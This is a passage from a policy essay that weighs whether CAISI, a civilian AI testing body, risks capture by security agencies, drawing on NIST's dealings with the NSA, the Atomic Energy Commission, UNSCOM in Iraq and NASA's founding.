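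NIST was less willing to replace standards that had come from the NSA. The NSA had chosen the starting numbers for 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. Felten explained that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million starting numbers until it found a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did, and Preneel reported that most experts did not believe the curves had a trapdoor. NIST knew of no attack on the curves but agreed to reconsider them and planned a public workshop.

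The two agencies had already replaced their 1989 memorandum in 2010. The new one, which Felten quotes, omitted the 60-day appeal and the ban on acting during a dispute. The joint group still had to review new techniques before the public saw them, to ensure they were consistent with national security. In February 2015 NIST was preparing another version.

### Competitions and outside cryptographers

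The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, is the strongest evidence that NIST can work without depending on the NSA. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from anywhere to submit algorithms and try to break each other's. It received 15 acceptable candidates and chose one by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rivest called AES "perhaps the jewel" among NIST's standards. The American government also uses AES for classified data, so the NSA would put American secrets at risk if it hid a serious weakness in it.

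Competitions give NIST the help of many experts outside the NSA, who can gain a reputation by finding mistakes. In 2016 NIST began another, for algorithms that should withstand future quantum computers. Six years later, two researchers in Leuven used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour, before NIST had made it a standard. Some cryptographers still worry about the NSA's part in these competitions. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the agency.

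NIST had already finished the open AES competition when it published the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, but it did not use an open process for the generator. Outside cryptographers found both the bias and the possible trapdoor, and many avoided using it, but NIST kept the generator for six years after their public warning. Competitions are also slow and expensive, so NIST cannot hold one for every standard. Preneel thought NIST published so many documents that outside researchers lacked the time to examine them all.

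## Where the comparisons fail

The Atomic Energy Commission spent most of its money on bombs, and NIST adopted a random number generator that probably let the NSA read other people's messages. Such cases can help predict whether a civilian body for AI will also give way to security agencies, but only if AI oversight shares the cause of the earlier outcome, and sometimes it doesn't.

### Agencies cannot be conquered

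In the Europe Otto Hintze described, a state that organised badly for war could disappear, as Poland did. The states that survived therefore tended to have strong armies and the taxes to pay for them, whether through planning or luck. Agencies inside a state, such as CAISI, do not go through this kind of selection. Amy Zegart's history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggests that a poorly designed agency can last for nearly forty years.

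Governments do close agencies, but not because another country's agency has done better. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because few people still trusted it to both promote and regulate reactors.

Hintze's theory can therefore apply to agencies only through a different mechanism, most obviously fear of foreign threats. A president who worries about China may move an AI testing centre closer to the intelligence agencies. But presidents can misjudge a threat, or reorganise an agency to please an ally or punish a company. A badly organised testing office may also never face anything that exposes its faults the way a lost war would expose an army's. So the theory gives little reason to expect oversight bodies in rival countries to end up alike.

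### Uranium and language models

| Point of comparison | Atomic Energy Commission | CAISI | Effect on security agencies' hold over CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owned all fissionable material | Companies own the models and can refuse a test | Weakens it |
| Scarce material | Could weigh plutonium and uranium | Anyone who holds a model can copy it | Strengthens it |
| Speed of change | New plants took years | New models appear within months | Strengthens it if the president listens to them |
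| Staff | About 6,700 in 1952, plus 136,000 employed by contractors | Probably 33 at most | Strengthens it |
| Founding law | Act of 1946 | None | Strengthens it, but helps the White House too |

Ownership matters most for the budget. When the Joint Chiefs wanted more bombs, they could get new reactors built because the commission was the only producer. CAISI makes nothing that the armed forces could order in bulk, and an agency that wants a model can get it from the developer, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos Preview. Developers can also withdraw from testing if security officials make it too unpleasant.

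President Truman could keep atomic bombs from the armed forces in 1948 by leaving the stockpile with civilians, because a bomb is in one place at a time. Models can be copied, and once the NSA has a copy, CAISI can no longer withhold the model. A model's danger also cannot be determined by a physical measurement such as weight, and CAISI may need the NSA's help to interpret a cyber test.

Fast-moving technology leaves less time for objections. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers had about three months to argue against the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided. The Commerce Department ordered limits on Fable 5 a day after Amazon's warning, too soon for outside scientists to intervene. But cabinet members and White House staff made the decision on Fable 5, so the NSA gained influence from the speed only through them.

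The Atomic Energy Commission could use its laboratories to check what the armed forces told it, whereas CAISI depends on other agencies for its most sensitive tests. The 1946 Act protected the commission's civilian authority but also gave the armed forces a permanent place inside it. The military has no such place in CAISI, but CAISI also has no legal protection when the White House tells it to stop publishing.

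Military orders took over the commission's budget through its factories. CAISI has no factories, so that budget is a poor guide to its future. Relying on others for expertise is a bigger danger for CAISI than it ever was for the commission.

### The debate over nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the subjects it describes concern relations between states, such as arms races, treaties and whether AI needs an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Works on domestic regulation mainly use the safety rules for nuclear power stations, where the armed forces matter little. Researchers seem to have paid much less attention to how military demand changes a civilian body from within.

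Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international organisation would have controlled nuclear raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the case relevant to AI because people saw at once that the technology was powerful, many feared it could end civilisation, and rival states were competing to develop it while the science was still changing quickly.

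Zaidi and Dafoe listed many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. States controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb did, while accidents with AI can seem theoretical or fantastic. More nuclear weapons add less strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. If they are right, security agencies may never feel that their AI is good enough.

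Some differences have shrunk since 2021. Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as widely shared and public, but American officials now keep a secret threshold for it, and developers guard what they know about their best models. The government also took Fable 5 off the market, although no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima had happened first.

Zaidi and Dafoe warned that early nuclear history is in effect a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommended studying how people made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. That advice also suits the Atomic Energy Commission. How the hydrogen bomb's supporters won, through the president and without a military veto, matters more than the fact that they won.

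They concluded that secrecy would probably play an important and perhaps harmful role. Hatz reports their argument that it can damage discussion inside an organisation and the trust needed for cooperation. She also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. Secrecy can fail to stop a determined rival and still keep a country's own scientists from correcting mistakes.

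Critics of the nuclear analogy often start with the materials. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a 2025 article on AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that need specific, unevenly distributed materials. AI has many more uses, and software is easy to move. Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which draws on more than 50 years of international monitoring under over a dozen agreements. In Hatz's summary, Baker thinks AI treaties might be about as easy to verify as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on advanced chips and experts develop the methods in time. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and counting them does not help once someone has released a trained model.

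Hatz defends the analogy even where the two technologies differ, arguing that it gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, makes ambitious proposals respectable and helps identify policies that will not work. It would be useful, for example, to learn that an IAEA for AI would fail. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but the analogy is a weak basis for predicting which way CAISI will go, because it can be useful in these ways even when the cases do not match.

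### Encryption standards that anyone can test

NIST's dealings with the NSA resemble CAISI's more closely, since both involve a small civilian staff that needs a security agency's expertise. The main difference is that NIST publishes its encryption standards, so outsiders could find the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. They cannot check a classified test of an AI model in the same way.

Buyers had some protection too, because they could ignore a standard they disliked, as most did with the NSA's signature algorithm and the Clipper chip. A developer can likewise decline to submit a model under Order 14409, but its customers have no rival threshold to choose. For both reasons, the NSA could probably have more influence over AI tests than the encryption case suggests.

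However, the comparison overstates the NSA's motive to distort test results. A weak encryption standard can give the agency access to messages worldwide for decades, whereas a misleading test result would give it no such access and would soon be outdated by a newer model. If the NSA wanted to exploit its role in testing, it would gain more from the flaws that models find in other people's software.

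### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how an intelligence service can exploit an inspection body. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and then to make sure that Iraq did not rebuild them. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons.

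Member states lent UNSCOM its weapons experts and paid them, according to the Arms Control Association. Charles Duelfer, the American who became its deputy head in 1993, recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that the first staff did not have maps. The United States provided maps, briefings and flights by U-2 spy planes, which he understood cost it about $7 million a year. Inspectors could prepare in secure rooms at an office in Bahrain run by the American, British, Canadian and Australian governments.

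In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had directed much of Iraq's weapons development, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released documents that showed UNSCOM's inspectors how much they had missed. Time reported that UNSCOM had no intelligence section of its own and wanted scanners to listen to the Iraqi security forces that were moving the hidden material. UNSCOM also got help from Israel.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about the eavesdropping on Iraqi radios. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that the United States gave them the material relevant to disarmament but kept other material. Press reports in January 1999 claimed that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped American planners choose bombing targets the month before. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, Lippman and Goshko (1999) report that Clinton administration officials called the intelligence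 they received a byproduct of the inspectors' work.

Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that in a second operation, unrelated to disarmament, American intelligence services had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment. The commission used video cameras to watch some of the more than 300 sites it monitored, and from March 1996 it sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and the hidden antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

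One American official told Gellman that the government had not wanted to depend on a multinational body for this access. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but thought discovery unlikely. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer about the operation so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but did not tell either of UNSCOM's chairmen, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler. Butler reportedly told an associate that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas.

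The spying reports badly damaged UNSCOM, but inspections had already stopped when they appeared. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the American and British air strikes that December. The reports made it much harder to send the same organisation back. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

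UNSCOM achieved a lot with help borrowed from outside the UN. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported for a UN review panel that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. The panel still wanted more inspectors on the UN's own payroll, an independent source of money and a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence services, which would supply information but receive none. In December 1999 the UN Security Council, in *UN Resolution 1284*, replaced UNSCOM with a new commission to be staffed by international civil servants. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

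Duelfer disagreed with part of this remedy. He admitted that "a lot" of information had gone back to governments through their nationals. But he said UNSCOM could send a borrowed expert home with one telephone call, whereas it could hardly dismiss a UN employee even if it suspected that Iraq was paying him. He also asked where else you would find specialists in ballistic missiles.

### When the tester also uses the model

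The NSA helps design the tests for frontier models and reportedly uses Mythos in its own cyberattacks. It could therefore do openly some of what American intelligence did secretly in Iraq, which was to use access granted for one purpose to serve another. Suppose that Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, finds an unknown flaw in a widely used firewall during a government test. The developer expects the manufacturer to hear about it, but the NSA may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign networks. No public evidence shows that the agency has exploited a test in this way.

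CAISI's position is closest to UNSCOM's with the radio scanners. Its taskforce openly aims to give findings to national security agencies for their own work, so developers know that some information will be shared, but they may not know how widely. A one-way rule like the one Amorim's panel recommended would protect them better, but it would stop CAISI from warning the agencies about dangerous models, which is one of its main tasks. A narrower rule could let CAISI pass on warnings while requiring it to report every software flaw to the manufacturer.

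UNSCOM is a poor comparison in other respects. Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing a war, whereas AI developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw. UNSCOM served many governments with conflicting interests, while CAISI and the NSA serve the same president. American intelligence also needed UNSCOM's relays because aircraft and satellites could hardly intercept the microwave signals. The NSA has less need for a cover because it can ask a company for a model directly.

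The damage could still spread beyond the agency responsible. If foreign customers came to believe that government testing helped the NSA attack them, they might avoid American models that the government had tested. UK AISI would have reason to worry too, because developers might become more cautious with all government testers.

### NASA and the choice of famous cases

The Atomic Energy Commission, Dual_EC_DRBG and UNSCOM are famous partly because security agencies got so much of what they wanted. They may therefore exaggerate how often that happens. Nobody seems to have made a full count, but an example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose security agencies came to dominate four of the twenty civilian bodies they worked with, and historians wrote about three of those four but only one of the other sixteen. Readers would find domination in three-quarters of the known cases, although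 the true rate was one in five.

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) was set up as a civilian agency, even though security fears prompted its creation. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Americans feared that Soviet rockets could soon reach their cities. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own space projects. President Eisenhower at first leaned towards leaving space to the defence department, but his science adviser, James Killian, favoured a civilian agency. Congress agreed with Killian, and NASA opened on 1 October 1958. It took over an existing civilian aviation research organisation with about 8,000 employees.

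The law put the defence department in charge of activities mainly connected with weapons, military operations or national defence, and let the president decide disputed cases. The Army gave up its Jet Propulsion Laboratory within months but kept Wernher von Braun's rocket team until 1960. Spy satellites stayed with the Air Force and the CIA. NASA's first seven astronauts were all military pilots.

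Civilian control also suited the armed forces in some ways. Since 1955 American officials had wanted a scientific satellite to fly over other countries first, so that spy satellites would meet less resistance later. Because the defence department kept its own space programme, it had less reason to take over NASA's. The NSA's direct access to AI developers may similarly protect CAISI from being taken over.

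That protection weakened around 1970, when NASA was struggling to get money for the Space Shuttle and wanted the Air Force's backing. The Air Force asked for a cargo bay long enough for its large satellites and for wings that would let the shuttle land far to either side of its path. NASA accepted both, and the shuttle became heavier and more complicated than its civilian missions required.
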